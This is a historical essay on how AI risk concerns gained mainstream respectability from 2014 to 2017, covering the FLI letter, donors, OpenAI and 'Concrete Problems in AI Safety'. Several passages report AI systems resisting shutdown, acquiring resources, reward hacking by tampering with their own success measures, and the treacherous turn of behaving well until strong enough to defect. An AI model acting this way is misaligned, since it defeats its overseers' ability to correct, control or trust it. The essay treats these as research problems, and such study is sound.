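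OpenAI was also an odd way to make AI risk respectable, because it gave people worried about the risk a prestigious employer but mostly built more capable AI. Neither Musk's draft of the announcement's opening nor Altman's revision mentioned extinction or loss of control. In January 2016, a correspondent whose name the court redacted warned Musk that publishing OpenAI's research might increase the danger. Sutskever replied that OpenAI could become less open as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for the moment, at least for recruitment.

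### Did a few rich donors buy an agenda?

Critics of AI safety, including Impett, have long complained about its wealthy patrons. When FLI published another open letter in 2023, the AI researcher Margaret Mitchell objected that it took questionable ideas for granted and promoted priorities that suited FLI's supporters over addressing the harms AI was already causing.

The critics can point to how few donors there were between 2014 and 2017. Musk and Open Philanthropy paid for all of FLI's first round of grants. Open Philanthropy then helped to fund the founding of the Berkeley centre and gave money to OpenAI, MIRI and FLI itself. In June 2015, Altman proposed that his laboratory be governed by himself, Musk, Bill Gates, Moskovitz and Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay. Recipients had reason to please such people. Open Philanthropy noticed this when its staff read the proposals and found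 fewer very strong ones than FLI, which was hoping for a grant, had led it to expect.

People who doubt that money caused the shift usually argue that the sums were tiny. Max Tegmark told Carrier Management (2015) that, until then, all the investment had gone into making AI systems more intelligent. FLI's first round of grants averaged about $190,000 per team, for up to three years of work. According to one of Brockman's emails, a Google researcher OpenAI hoped to hire was earning about $765,000 a year in cash and shares. Google had bought DeepMind for more than fifty times the total of FLI's first round.

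Donors probably did not buy the AI field's opinion. Researchers could earn far more by ignoring AI risk, and anonymous surveys show no clear rise in private concern over the years when the money arrived. There is a stronger case that donors decided what AI safety would be about. FLI's first round of grants was worth about three years of MIRI's and FHI's budgets combined, and in a field that small, one donor could decide which questions got studied.

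However, the winners included studies of weapons and the economy, which Musk and Open Philanthropy would hardly have paid for if they had wanted only to promote Bostrom's ideas. Open Philanthropy's staff said they were glad of the variety, because they didn't know which research would turn out to matter. When donors did try to use money as leverage, they mostly tried to influence how an organisation was run, and they didn't always succeed. In September 2017 an associate of Musk's reported hearing from Altman that Karnofsky was annoyed by plans to make OpenAI a profit-making company and might offer it more money to stay a charity. OpenAI created a profit-making arm anyway in 2019.

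Some money came before the respectability, but the sums were small. Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel were funding work on AI risk when most AI researchers still thought the subject silly, and Tallinn helped to pay for the Puerto Rico conference. Without donors like them, the conference that Open Philanthropy waited for, and where Musk promised $10 million, might not have happened.

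## How did milder wording win support, and what did it cost?

Between 2014 and 2016, people worried about AI risk increasingly described it in words that sceptics could accept. Much of the research that FLI and Open Philanthropy funded was hard to object to, such as finding ways to check that a system does what its designers intended, and the documents promoting it were worded just as mildly. The milder wording brought in many more supporters but also made it harder to tell what they were supporting.

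### From "Friendly AI" to "robust and beneficial"

The older vocabulary was associated with a small group. The Singularity Institute had named itself after a runaway rise in machine intelligence, and its goal was "Friendly AI", a superintelligent system that would want what was good for people. A researcher who used the term "singularity" or "Friendly AI" sounded like a member of the group. "Friendly" also misleadingly suggested a machine with warm feelings.

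The institute's language changed gradually after it became MIRI in 2013. It called its 2014 technical agenda "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests". By 2015, according to GiveWell, it described its purpose as mathematical research to ensure that "smarter-than-human artificial intelligence has a positive impact". In 2016 it called a second agenda "Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems". *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a MIRI talk from the same year, explains the second agenda on the grounds that future general AI may have a lot in common with present-day machine learning, so researchers can already ask how to make such systems act as intended. The new title therefore reflected a change in the research as well as in the presentation.

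The terms that caught on elsewhere were vaguer. "Robust and beneficial" came from FLI's open letter, FLI called its second conference "Beneficial AI", and "AI safety" became the usual name for the field. Few people would object to making AI robust and beneficial, and "AI safety" sounds like aviation safety, an ordinary part of engineering. The new label also improved the standing of people who had used the old ones. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) calls Bostrom, Yudkowsky and MIRI's director, Luke Muehlhauser, "AI safety researchers" and lists them in the same paragraph as the president of AAAI and several Google staff.

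### What the 2015 letter asked people to sign

The letter is only four paragraphs long and makes about five claims: AI research is progressing steadily, its effect on society will probably grow, the potential benefits are huge, researchers should therefore study how to avoid "potential pitfalls", and some of that work can start today. It recommends more research to keep increasingly capable systems robust and beneficial, and explains that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do".

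FLI's 2015 open letter doesn't explain what the pitfalls of AI are. It never mentions superintelligence, extinction or loss of control, and it doesn't call for a slowdown. It comes closest to discussing the distant future in a polite reference to AAAI's 2009 panel, which had been sceptical. FLI was much more direct when describing itself. In a passage GiveWell quotes from the same year, it said it was "working to mitigate existential risks facing humanity" and was focusing on human-level AI.

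Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and FHI's Daniel Dewey wrote the research priorities document that the Future of Life Institute attached to the letter. It does discuss superintelligence, but only after unemployment, self-driving cars, autonomous weapons and privacy. The technical problems come under four headings: verification (did the designers build the system right?), validity (did they build the right system?), security against tampering, and control (if they built it wrong, can they still fix it?). The example for validity is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible, which keeps emptying its container to clean up the same dirt again.

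Each heading has a short-term and a long-term version, and much of Bostrom's argument is in the long-term version of "control". There, Russell, Tegmark and Dewey explain that a system pursuing a task has a reason to avoid being switched off and to acquire resources. Bostrom had concluded that such behaviour could end in human extinction, but they wrote that it "could lead to undesired consequences". They left the intelligence explosion until just before the conclusion and introduced it by quoting the 2009 panel's "overall skepticism". The document's most alarming phrase, that superintelligent systems might "threaten humanity", is quoted from the long-running Stanford study that Eric Horvitz had started. Russell, Tegmark and Dewey thus put catastrophe on the research agenda without having to say in their own words that it might happen.

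They also kept the case for long-term research undemanding. The chance of AI surpassing people at most mental tasks need only be "non-negligible", they argued, just as a homeowner buys insurance without expecting a fire. A simple way to write this reasoning is that research is worth paying for if

p × r × L > c

where p is the probability of a disaster, r is the share of that probability the research would remove, L is the size of the loss and c is the cost. If L is enormous and c is small, someone who puts p at 10% and someone who puts it at 0.1% can both approve. The comparison with insurance is a little too generous, though, because an insurance policy pays out after a fire and research may achieve nothing. Andrew Ng's complaint that nobody knew how to work on the problem was about r. The list of research topics was the best available answer to it.

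A signatory didn't need to accept even this argument. Someone who cared only about reliable self-driving cars could agree with every sentence of the letter, and so could someone who expected superintelligence to kill everyone. Stop Killer Robots (2015), a campaign against autonomous weapons, reported on the letter because weapons were among its topics. About 70 people had signed when the Future of Life Institute published the letter on 11 January, and more than 4,000 had signed a week later. The institute now gives a total of 11,251. The signatories include Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Etzioni, as well as the three best-known pioneers of deep learning, Hinton, Bengio and LeCun. Hinton and Bengio were playing down the danger at the time. Russell and colleagues also published the letter in AAAI's magazine, where the editor noted that many of the society's fellows had signed.

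The Future of Life Institute was pleased to find so much agreement among AI researchers. Its *What AI researchers say about risks from AI* (2015) sums up their shared view as "hype is bad and research into potential risks is good". That summary was probably accurate, but it's hard to think of anyone who would disagree with it.

### The press coverage

The mild wording didn't prevent alarming headlines. Tegmark complained in *Let's Get Prepared!* (2015) that within a day the media had called the letter "apocalyptic" and a warning of a "robot uprising". Viktoriya Krakovna, another founder of FLI, told Popular Science she was alarmed that reporters wrote almost exclusively about superintelligence, when FLI had wanted to show that AI researchers were responsible. The magazine called the letter "pretty bloodless" and attacked CNET and the BBC for their coverage. The BBC's headline said experts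 had pledged "to rein in AI research", although the letter had asked for more research.

Coverage was more varied than Tegmark suggested. In their headlines, The Guardian quoted the word "pitfalls" and The Telegraph said scientists were calling for caution. CIO gave its article a very calm title, *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly*, but mentioned AI "developing beyond human control" in the line beneath it.

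Reporters also had some reason to connect the letter with catastrophe. Musk and Hawking had signed it, weeks after their own warnings, and an organisation concerned with existential risk had published it. Within days Musk announced his $10 million gift and said that one could construct scenarios where "recovery of human civilization does not occur". In the essay where he complained about scaremongering, Tegmark wrote that thinking machines might be the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity. He also compared people to ants living where someone wants to build a hydroelectric dam. The worst headlines misreported the letter, but they were close to right about what worried some of the people behind it.

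The milder wording also failed to satisfy opponents who disliked the cause itself. Russell, Tegmark and Dewey had "vigorously" rejected the label "anti-AI" in their research priorities. But by the end of 2015 the think tank that gave the "Luddite Award" was calling supporters of this research "AI detractors". Russell and Tegmark (2015) called this "rather bizarre" in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*.

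### A cleaning robot instead of paperclips

The letter had said there was concrete work to do. In June 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) described some of it in enough detail for a machine-learning researcher to begin. Three of the six researchers who wrote it, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, were the friends whose judgement Holden Karnofsky had relied on when considering how fast AI might advance. A fourth, Paul Christiano, had a grant from FLI.

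"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" dealt with "accidents", meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. It described three ways a designer could go wrong. The system's objective may be wrong. The objective may be right but impractical to check often, so the system has to guess. Or the objective may be right, but the system may still do harm because it is learning by trial and error or has learned from unsuitable data. The paper derived five problems from these and illustrated each with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. The robot examples in the table below come from the paper, but it mostly left readers to imagine what appears in the last column.

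| Problem | What the cleaning robot might do | What a far more capable system might do |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is quicker | Destroy things people need because its objective doesn't mention them |
| Reward hacking | Disable its own vision so that it sees no mess | Take control of whatever measures its success |
| Scalable oversight | Throw out a phone because it can't keep asking who owns things | Make harmful decisions faster than people can check them |
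| Safe exploration | Put a wet mop in an electrical socket | Try something with irreversible results |
| Distributional shift | Clean a factory floor as if it were an office | Behave well in tests and badly in the world |

The paperclip story is an extreme case of a negative side effect. Amodei and colleagues considered how to prevent side effects without listing every object a robot mustn't break. One way is to subtract a penalty from the robot's reward for any change it finds in its surroundings:

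reward = points for the task − λ × d(current state, starting state)

Here d measures how different the two states are, and λ sets how much the difference matters. This fails because the robot would also try to stop everyone else from changing anything. It would be better to compare the current state with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, but "doing nothing" is hard to define, since a robot that suddenly stops moving while carrying a heavy box may do a lot of damage.

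"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also discusses penalising a robot for having influence, measured by its "empowerment", which is roughly how much information its choice of actions can carry about its future. But a robot that can only choose whether to press a button has just one bit of empowerment, even if the button cuts off electricity to a million homes.

Amodei and colleagues acknowledged that none of these ideas was a solution. But students could experiment with them, which nobody could do with the paperclip story. A student could build a simple simulated room, try one of the penalties, see how it failed and write a paper about a better one.

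Some of the problems came from people who had long worried about AI risk. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* credits Stuart Armstrong of FHI with an informal version of the side-effects problem, and describes reward hacking as a more general form of "wireheading", an older term for a system tampering with its own reward. Yet it lists FHI and MIRI under the heading "Futurist Community" and contrasts their work with its own "empirical study of practical safety problems". It says that one "need not invoke these extreme scenarios" to discuss accidents, and that invoking them can lead to imprecise speculation. The announcement on Google's research blog, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (Olah, 2016), was just as careful, calling the five problems "minor issues today" that would matter for future systems.

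The approach worked. MIT Technology Review described Google as "trying to carve out a middle way" in the argument over superintelligence. In an interview that FLI published as *Transcript* (Conn, 2016), Amodei told Seth Baum, head of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, that the response had been better than he expected. He cited headlines such as "Google Gets Practical About AI Concerns". Etzioni, who would publish his sceptical poll that September, said of the paper, "These are the right people asking the right questions." Amodei thought many sceptics had objected mainly to the subject's vagueness and liked problems one could "sit down and write a paper on".

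He was judging the reception of his own work, but Etzioni's praise supports his view. The wording may not fully explain the friendlier press, though, because the open letter had been about as mild. The letter's signatories included Musk and Hawking, whereas *Concrete Problems* came from engineers at a company investing heavily in AI.

### What did it cost?

The first drawback of the mild wording was that it made the signatures hard to interpret. GiveWell's staff couldn't say how far the signatories meant to support research on loss of control, and they called FLI's list of research topics "very broad, and open to multiple possible interpretations". Even Bart Selman, who helped write the letter, wasn't much worried about superintelligence. A letter that named the danger would almost certainly have attracted fewer AI researchers, but each signature would have been stronger evidence of concern.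 FLI eventually published such a letter in September 2025, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, and more than 134,000 people have signed it.

A broad label could also direct effort towards easier problems. Amodei and colleagues proposed, as one experiment, building a speech recogniser that detects when an unfamiliar accent makes its output uncertain. Such work is useful, but a researcher could spend a career on it without considering a system that resists being switched off. The focus on accidents also left out dangers that are hard to test in a laboratory. GiveWell reports that Amodei himself thought one of the most serious and least studied risks was that advanced AI might upset the military balance between countries, including nuclear deterrence. His paper mentions the misuse of AI only in a list of related problems.

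Four years later, the danger that had started the discussion was still largely missing from technical writing. Critch and Krueger (2020) wrote in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* that they knew of no technical research agenda that explicitly discussed AI's risk to human existence at length. They knew of both MIRI agendas, FLI's priorities and *Concrete Problems*, so they must have meant "at length" strictly. One reason they gave was that researchers preferred to describe their work in terms of smaller, more concrete applications. Krueger criticized this habit as an insider, since he had given Amodei and colleagues feedback on *Concrete Problems*.

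Critch and Krueger also worried that methods that work on current systems could create a false sense of security. Turning off a malfunctioning machine is a good plan when the machine is simple, but it may be impossible if a country relies on the machine to distribute food, or if the machine has planned ahead to prevent the shutdown.

Other critics say "AI safety" is too narrow in practice. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, found that there was still no agreement on what belongs in the field. Many people define it as preventing any harm from AI but then speak as if it were mainly about future catastrophes. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that this pushes research on bias and privacy to the margins and affects which experts governments consult. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matched three of the five problems to real cases and looked for aspects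 of those cases that existing frameworks handled badly. The label therefore let two groups use the same name for different subjects, rather than simply making people forget about extinction, and each group could feel that the other had taken over the name.

Defenders of the milder approach usually argue that work on present systems was the best route to the harder problems. Amodei told Baum that if a system more powerful than people had the faults described in his paper, "that's how you get to some of the scenarios that Bostrom is describing". He wanted to study these faults in existing systems so that researchers could test an idea, find out which part was wrong and try again. GiveWell also expected research on long-term and short-term problems to overlap. Even Critch and Krueger called the overlap "a feature, not a bug", because it would help people with different concerns work together.

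This defence depends on whether solutions for weak systems will also work for strong ones. Solutions to reward hacking might plausibly carry over, since weak systems already game their scores and researchers can watch it happen. They are less likely to help with Bostrom's treacherous turn, in which a system behaves well until it is strong enough to get away with behaving badly. Early experiments could look reassuring only because the systems were too weak to benefit from pretending. Still, the realistic alternative in 2016 was for most machine-learning researchers to do no work on the subject.

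### Was it strategy or sincere uncertainty?

The motives behind the letter varied. Tegmark reportedly circulated it to find common ground between people who considered superintelligence a grave danger and people like Etzioni, who thought one-sided coverage was hurting AI's reputation. Tegmark's own views went far beyond those in the letter, so for him the mild wording was at least partly strategic. But he didn't hide those views, and published his much blunter essay the same month. Russell was just as open about his worries.

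Selman, however, seems to have been sincere about the letter's emphasis. He told Popular Science that the letter was meant to calm the hysteria in the press and draw attention to nearer problems, such as a mortgage company's software breaking privacy law by digging too far into an applicant's data. The letter had ten authors, and it was probably close to the strongest statement all ten would accept.

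*Concrete Problems* is moderate more because of a view about how to do research. Amodei told Baum that he had found Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's work thought-provoking, that people might eventually face their extreme scenarios, and that he was glad someone was thinking about them. He called his disagreement with them "more tactical", meaning that he trusted experiments more than reasoning about machines nobody had built.

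The emphasis changed with the audience. In GiveWell's August 2015 report, Amodei and Steinhardt recommended research on systems that learn people's values, detect when they are likely to be wrong and cope with changed conditions. GiveWell presented this research to readers interested in global catastrophes as a way to reduce risks "including loss of control". Ten months later, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" presented similar work to machine-learning researchers as a way to prevent accidents with cleaning robots. Both descriptions were true, and the paper did say its problems would become more important as AI improved.

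Some researchers may have chosen mild language mainly to protect themselves. Critch and Krueger thought that sensational reporting had deterred academics from writing about extinction, and they cited research suggesting that climate scientists understate their estimates to avoid seeming alarmist. Conn noticed something similar at the White House workshops in 2016. Many speakers insisted on discussing only short-term issues, then described research on control and transparency that would matter for advanced AI too. Their talks didn't reveal whether they had no interest in superintelligence or preferred not to mention it in front of their colleagues.

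## How do participants, scholars and critics weigh the explanations?

Few people have tried to explain the whole change rather than argue for one cause. Historians have written little about these years, so most accounts come from people who work on AI risk, social scientists who have studied them, or critics who dislike what the field became. Nearly all of them have some stake in the answer.

### Accounts from inside the field

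Richard Ngo, a researcher who worked at DeepMind and then at OpenAI, sorts the people in AI safety into waves and puts the main break at 2014 or 2015. After that, he says, the field became more professional and more interested in growing. He mentions Bostrom's book, the Puerto Rico conference, the founding of OpenAI and effective altruists' efforts to steer people into the subject, but he doesn't say which mattered most. He warns that his groupings rest on "fuzzy intuitions gained via gossip and other unreliable sources". He probably puts the break in the right place, but he doesn't explain why these events all happened within a year and a half of one another.

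In a series of essays in 2026, Ngo attributed AI risk's new respectability to the field's pursuit of prestige. He thinks Bostrom tried to make the danger a prestigious concern with his book, FLI gathered notable people at its conferences, and Open Philanthropy then gave out money largely according to prestige. His best evidence is the grants of 2017, when OpenAI got eight times as much as MIRI, which had been making the case for AI risk long before OpenAI existed. University groups got almost $10 million. Daniel Dewey, who worked for Open Philanthropy, justified the modest support for MIRI's kind of research partly by saying that it "has not gained much support among AI researchers". The opinions of AI researchers, most of whom hadn't worked on the danger, therefore helped decide who got money to study it.

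This fits Karnofsky's own account that he once thought MIRI's lack of endorsements was the most important fact about it. But factors other than prestige could also explain the size of the grants. A laboratory hiring machine-learning researchers could spend $30 million much more easily than a small institute, and the grant also got Karnofsky a seat on OpenAI's board. Ngo admits he wasn't close enough to the community at the time to know how deliberately it courted famous people. He also acknowledges that he has a reason to think donors undervalued the kind of theoretical research MIRI favoured, because he now does it himself.

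Ngo thinks Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction, which critics used to mock its author, recruited far more people who could think clearly about the problem than seeking prestige through outreach to famous people did. If Ngo is right, what made the subject respectable was quite different from what brought in its best researchers.

In *What just happened?* (2026), one of these essays, Ngo describes a turn towards practical experiments at about the time OpenAI began and Open Philanthropy became active. He gives most of the intellectual credit to Paul Christiano, who co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Christiano suggested that people might build "prosaic" general AI with methods much like those they already had, without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence. If so, experiments on existing networks could also be research on the eventual danger, and machine-learning researchers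 could work on AI risk without changing fields.

That is a real reason for the two groups to come together, unrelated to tact or money. However, the milestones Ngo cites in Christiano's writing date from 2018 and 2019, so they explain what the field became better than how it first won acceptance. Ngo also thinks the field lost a lot by fitting in. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* quotes him as saying that the field gave up clarity about general AI for "conformity to the ML ontology", meaning machine-learning researchers' way of dividing up the subject.

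Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, tell the story mainly as one of improving ideas. In their history, speculation gave way in the 2000s to more rigorous reasoning about AI systems as rational agents, using decision theory and probability, and this work culminated in Bostrom's book. They say only that the publicity around the book "may have contributed" to the later growth in research and funding. They discuss deep learning in a separate section, which they call an interlude.

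The chapter is part of a book that Martin Rees of CSER helped to edit, and people in a young discipline naturally describe its history as a growth in rigour. The ideas did improve. But MIRI was writing formal papers before 2014, and reviewers still rejected some of them because they found the motivation strange, so rigour wasn't enough to make the motivation respectable. Rees's own case seems to show that a person could take the risk seriously while wanting nothing to do with the people who had publicised it. Burden and colleagues recall that in *Our Final Century* he placed Kurzweil and the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge "at the very edge (or even beyond) the visionary fringe", and that he compared belief in a coming singularity to belief in the Rapture. He later co-founded CSER.

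Belfield (2020) gives a more political account in *Activism by the AI Community*. Belfield, who worked at CSER, credits sustained activism by the AI community with the open letters, the principles and the new research centres. He notes that more than a dozen other sets of AI principles followed Asilomar's, and that the community contributed to over 30 national and international AI strategies.

This account rightly gives AI researchers an active part, since Russell, Horvitz and DeepMind's founders helped to organise the Puerto Rico meeting. But "the AI community" only loosely describes the people behind that meeting, who included a cosmologist and a technology investor. Belfield also lists Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI beside New York's AI Now Institute, which studies AI's present effects on society. Counting both as successes of one movement makes it look larger and obscures which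 part of it was concerned about losing control of AI.

### Studies by social scientists

Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, give the most weight to a shared culture and rich donors. In their view, the people worried about AI risk had unusual ties to transhumanism, the online "rationalist" community around Yudkowsky and effective altruism, and these ties, together with a close relationship with major donors, help explain the field's influence in leading AI companies during the 2010s. They think the field moved from a niche to the mainstream later, in the 2020s, after generative AI had become popular.

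Campos and Schiff call the result an elite-led project and contrast it with the climate and animal welfare movements. People in those movements presented their concerns early on as social problems that the public could care about and campaign on, while people worried about AI presented theirs as a technical problem that few members of the public cared about. Campos and Schiff think the closest comparisons are the open-source internet and nuclear safety communities, where a small number of experts also did most of the work.

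The description fits 2015 very well, when the main events were a private meeting, a few large gifts and a letter whose most influential signatories were leading scientists. Bostrom's book and Musk's warnings reached a mass audience, but nobody asked that audience to do much.

Campos and Schiff's most useful evidence is that Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis and Shane Legg to Peter Thiel, MIRI's main donor, who became DeepMind's first investor. DeepMind, whose programs later helped persuade researchers that general AI was possible, therefore got early money through the same small network that was warning about AI. This makes it harder to treat progress in AI as independent of the people who worried about it. However, the 2012 ImageNet winner came from a university team in Toronto, and Campos and Schiff describe no such connection there.

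The elite reading is an incomplete explanation because the earlier failures were elite projects too. Bill Joy was about as well connected as anyone in computing, and the president of the field's main society convened the 2009 panel. Campos and Schiff also misdate the founding of FHI (2005, not 2003) and Bostrom's book (2014, not 2013). These errors are small, but they matter because the order of events is much of the evidence here. Campos runs a non-profit that works on AI risk, so the chapter isn't entirely an outsider's view.

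The best-known outside study of the community is "Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety", which Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues published in the journal *First Monday* in 2024. They argue that several overlapping groups merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. They examine how it sustains itself through web forums, career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers and prize competitions. They open with a student who joins a reading group, reads *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models and spends the evenings reading forum posts about making such models safer.

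*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises the findings that the community gains influence from close-knit networks and shared jargon, relies heavily on trust and reputation, and risks groupthink. It proposes a code of practice that would make the community's claims easier for outsiders to check.

The study has clear limits as an explanation of 2014 to 2017. Ahmed and colleagues mostly studied how the community worked by the early 2020s, and they date its entry into the mainstream to 2022, helped by a large amount of money from the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried. Forums and prizes can explain how members persuade newcomers and one another, but they can't easily explain why Eric Horvitz or Tom Dietterich, who had successful careers elsewhere, signed FLI's letter.

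One of their observations, that members of the community spread out into companies, universities and policy organisations, does apply to the earlier years. If a philosopher at Oxford, a grant-maker in San Francisco and a researcher at a laboratory all say that AI risk is serious, a reader may count three independent opinions, although the three may have formed them by talking to each other. The long list of friendships and shared houses that Open Philanthropy disclosed in 2015 suggests that this was already a problem.

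Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott compared AI safety with two other effective altruist causes, fighting tropical diseases and growing meat from animal cells. Their study, *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (2025), drew on Taillandier's 46 interviews with people in effective altruism, existential risk research and transhumanism between 2016 and 2021, with 15 more on AI safety. They found that, besides paying for research, effective altruists challenge established experts and try to reshape whole fields of expertise.

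Effective altruists usually rank causes by how large a problem is, how easily someone could make progress on it, and how much others have neglected it. Most donors avoid a subject that experts think is silly, but the last criterion gave effective altruists a reason to look at AI risk, because the experts' lack of interest kept it neglected. They still had some doubts about credentials. One interviewee asked how far "a smart but non-expert person" could get by reading, and another remarked that "everybody is self-taught". Both considerations seem to have influenced Karnofsky, who wanted a neglected problem but waited for some experts to take it seriously. Taillandier works at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, one of the centres founded in 2015, but she writes about the movement more as an observer than as a supporter.

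Other scholars put more weight on language. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, calls AI safety a "boundary object", something that lets different groups cooperate on a loose common understanding without agreeing on a definition. He was writing about recent American policy, where the White House used "safety" to cover discrimination and a Californian bill used it mainly for mass casualties. The idea suits the 2015 letter even better, since a signatory could have had either kind of harm in mind. It explains how the coalition held together, but not why people wanted to join it.

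Academics outside the field sometimes repeat its own account of itself. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) describes AI safety as a "nascent" field with "recent high-profile endorsements" from computer scientists and philosophers such as Russell and Bostrom. It is odd to call Bostrom an endorser, since he had helped create the subject, but the description shows how effective the use of his name had been.

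### The critics' accounts

In *The Invention of "Ethical AI"* (The Intercept, 2019), Rodrigo Ochigame argued that AI researchers suddenly began to talk about ethics because technology companies promoted the subject to avoid legal limits on what they could sell. Companies would accept voluntary principles, or mild laws that required technical adjustments, but not bans. For example, while several cities were banning facial recognition, Microsoft lobbied for laws that would require tests for bias instead.

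Ochigame had first-hand evidence from 14 months in the AI ethics group of Joichi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab. The lab belonged to the Partnership on AI, which five large companies had founded in 2016. Ito complained to a financier by private email that the Partnership's members "water down stuff we try to say" about algorithms used to decide who should stay in jail before trial. Ochigame also describes a meeting where Ito and DeepMind's Mustafa Suleyman, the Partnership's founding co-chair, discussed how "AI ethics" had turned into whitewashing, though both said they had meant well at the start. Ochigame is not a neutral source, having urged Ito to leave the Partnership and volunteered with a group that wants to abolish prisons, but the emails are hard to dismiss.

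The article is about bias, policing and weapons, and hardly at all about extinction. The lobbying it describes dates from 2016 onwards, too late to have produced the open letter. Organised business also tended to oppose talk of runaway AI in these years, as the US Chamber of Commerce did in its comments to the White House. This opposition is evidence against the claim that companies were trying to make AI risk respectable in 2015.

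Ochigame's account does help explain 2016 and 2017, when "AI and society" became a safe and well-funded topic. The Ethics and Governance of AI Fund, which Ito helped to direct, had $27 million, almost four times what FLI gave out in its first round. Most of it came from the investors Pierre Omidyar and Reid Hoffman. Omidyar also funds The Intercept, as the article discloses. A researcher worried about losing control of AI could now attend the same meetings as people worried about biased software without seeming out of place. Companies may have made AI risk more respectable in this way without wanting to.

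Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias in AI, and the philosopher Émile Torres blame an ideology. In a 2024 paper, which Gebru's research institute, DAIR, presents in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they examine how general AI became a dominant goal of the field. "TESCREAL" stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, Cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres treat these as a single movement with roots in eugenics, whose followers hope superintelligence will bring about a utopia. Torres writes in *TESCREAL* that the movement dates back to the early 1990s and has been enormously influential in Silicon Valley "since about 2015".

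Their theory explains why the people who said AI might kill everyone were so often funding or building it, which puzzles many newcomers. If someone believes that superintelligence will bring humanity either paradise or nothing, it makes sense both to fear it and to help create it. The history partly supports this. Campos and Schiff, who are far more sympathetic to the field, also trace it to transhumanism and point out that MIRI first wanted to speed up general AI.

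However, an ideology that had existed since the early 1990s can't by itself explain a change in 2014 or 2015. Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* suggests that some believers began to worry as general AI came closer, but Campos and Schiff date MIRI's change of direction to 2005, when hardly anyone in the field thought it was close. The theory also does little to explain the new supporters. Russell and Dietterich both treated safety as an engineering problem, which doesn't require a belief in a post-human utopia.

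A defender of AI safety would also answer that an argument's origins don't settle whether it is sound. This is correct, and the argument about badly specified goals is just as strong when made by someone who has never heard of transhumanism. But Gebru and Torres are partly making a claim about power, which this reply doesn't address. Even if they are wrong about the danger's importance, they may be right that a small group with unusual beliefs had great influence over which dangers got money. Gebru and Torres too have an interest, since they want attention and funding to go to the harms AI is already causing.

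Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who edited a 2024 issue of *First Monday* on AI and power, made a broader version of the claim. In their introduction, which Hendrix (2024) quotes in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, they write that what people can say in mainstream computer science seems constrained by "the power, wealth, and ideology of a small cohort of industrialists". This may describe the 2020s, but it fits the taboo before 2014 poorly, because computer scientists felt unable to discuss AI risk even though Thiel and Tallinn, both rich industrialists, were already paying for work on it.

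### How other young fields grew

Comparing AI risk with other fields is another way to judge what mattered. Muehlhauser (2017), in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, did this for Open Philanthropy, choosing cases partly because they resembled AI risk research in mid-2016. He had previously directed MIRI, so he knew the subject first-hand, and Open Philanthropy wanted advice it could use. He mainly found that people have already tried most of the obvious ways to build a field, and that they often work. These include donor funding for workshops, conferences, fellowships, professorships, centres and open grant competitions.

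FLI, Open Philanthropy and the universities did nearly all of these things between 2015 and 2017. On this evidence, AI risk's new respectability needs no unusual explanation, since its supporters used fairly standard methods. But the finding may overstate how well these methods work, because Muehlhauser also chose cases with good sources, and people are more likely to write the history of a field that succeeded.

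His most detailed case is bioethics. Until the 1960s, American doctors were the accepted authorities on medical ethics. Then new procedures such as heart transplants, and scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated, raised questions that most doctors didn't want to spend time on. Theologians, philosophers and others began to study these questions full-time, with money from foundations. The Kennedy Institute of Ethics, founded in 1971, had 20 full-time scholars within three years. In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics, but 84% of medical schools required one in ethics or bioethics by 1984.

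Money and new technology don't fully explain the rise of American bioethics. Muehlhauser quotes the historian Robert Baker, who points out that Europe had the same disruptive inventions, but its medical societies kept control of medical ethics, and bioethicists there remained secondary. American doctors had left the subject alone, so outsiders took it over.

AI researchers had similarly left the question of control alone, which gave Bostrom and Yudkowsky room to define it. But the outsiders in AI never took over from the experts. They needed Russell and his colleagues to vouch for the problem, and then machine-learning researchers to work on it, because philosophers who could advise a hospital on ethics lacked the technical skills to build a safer neural network.

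Molecular nanotechnology is a more worrying comparison. In the 1980s the engineer Eric Drexler popularised the idea of tiny machines that would build things atom by atom. Muehlhauser thinks that hostility between its advocates and chemists plausibly stunted the field's growth, as hostility between cryonics advocates and cryobiologists did for cryonics. He attributes this partly to advocates who courted the public before doing much technical work and who disparaged scientists in neighbouring fields. The US government did spend large sums on "nanotechnology" after 2000, but most of the money went to research in chemistry, materials and electronics at very small scales, and very little went to Drexler's programme.

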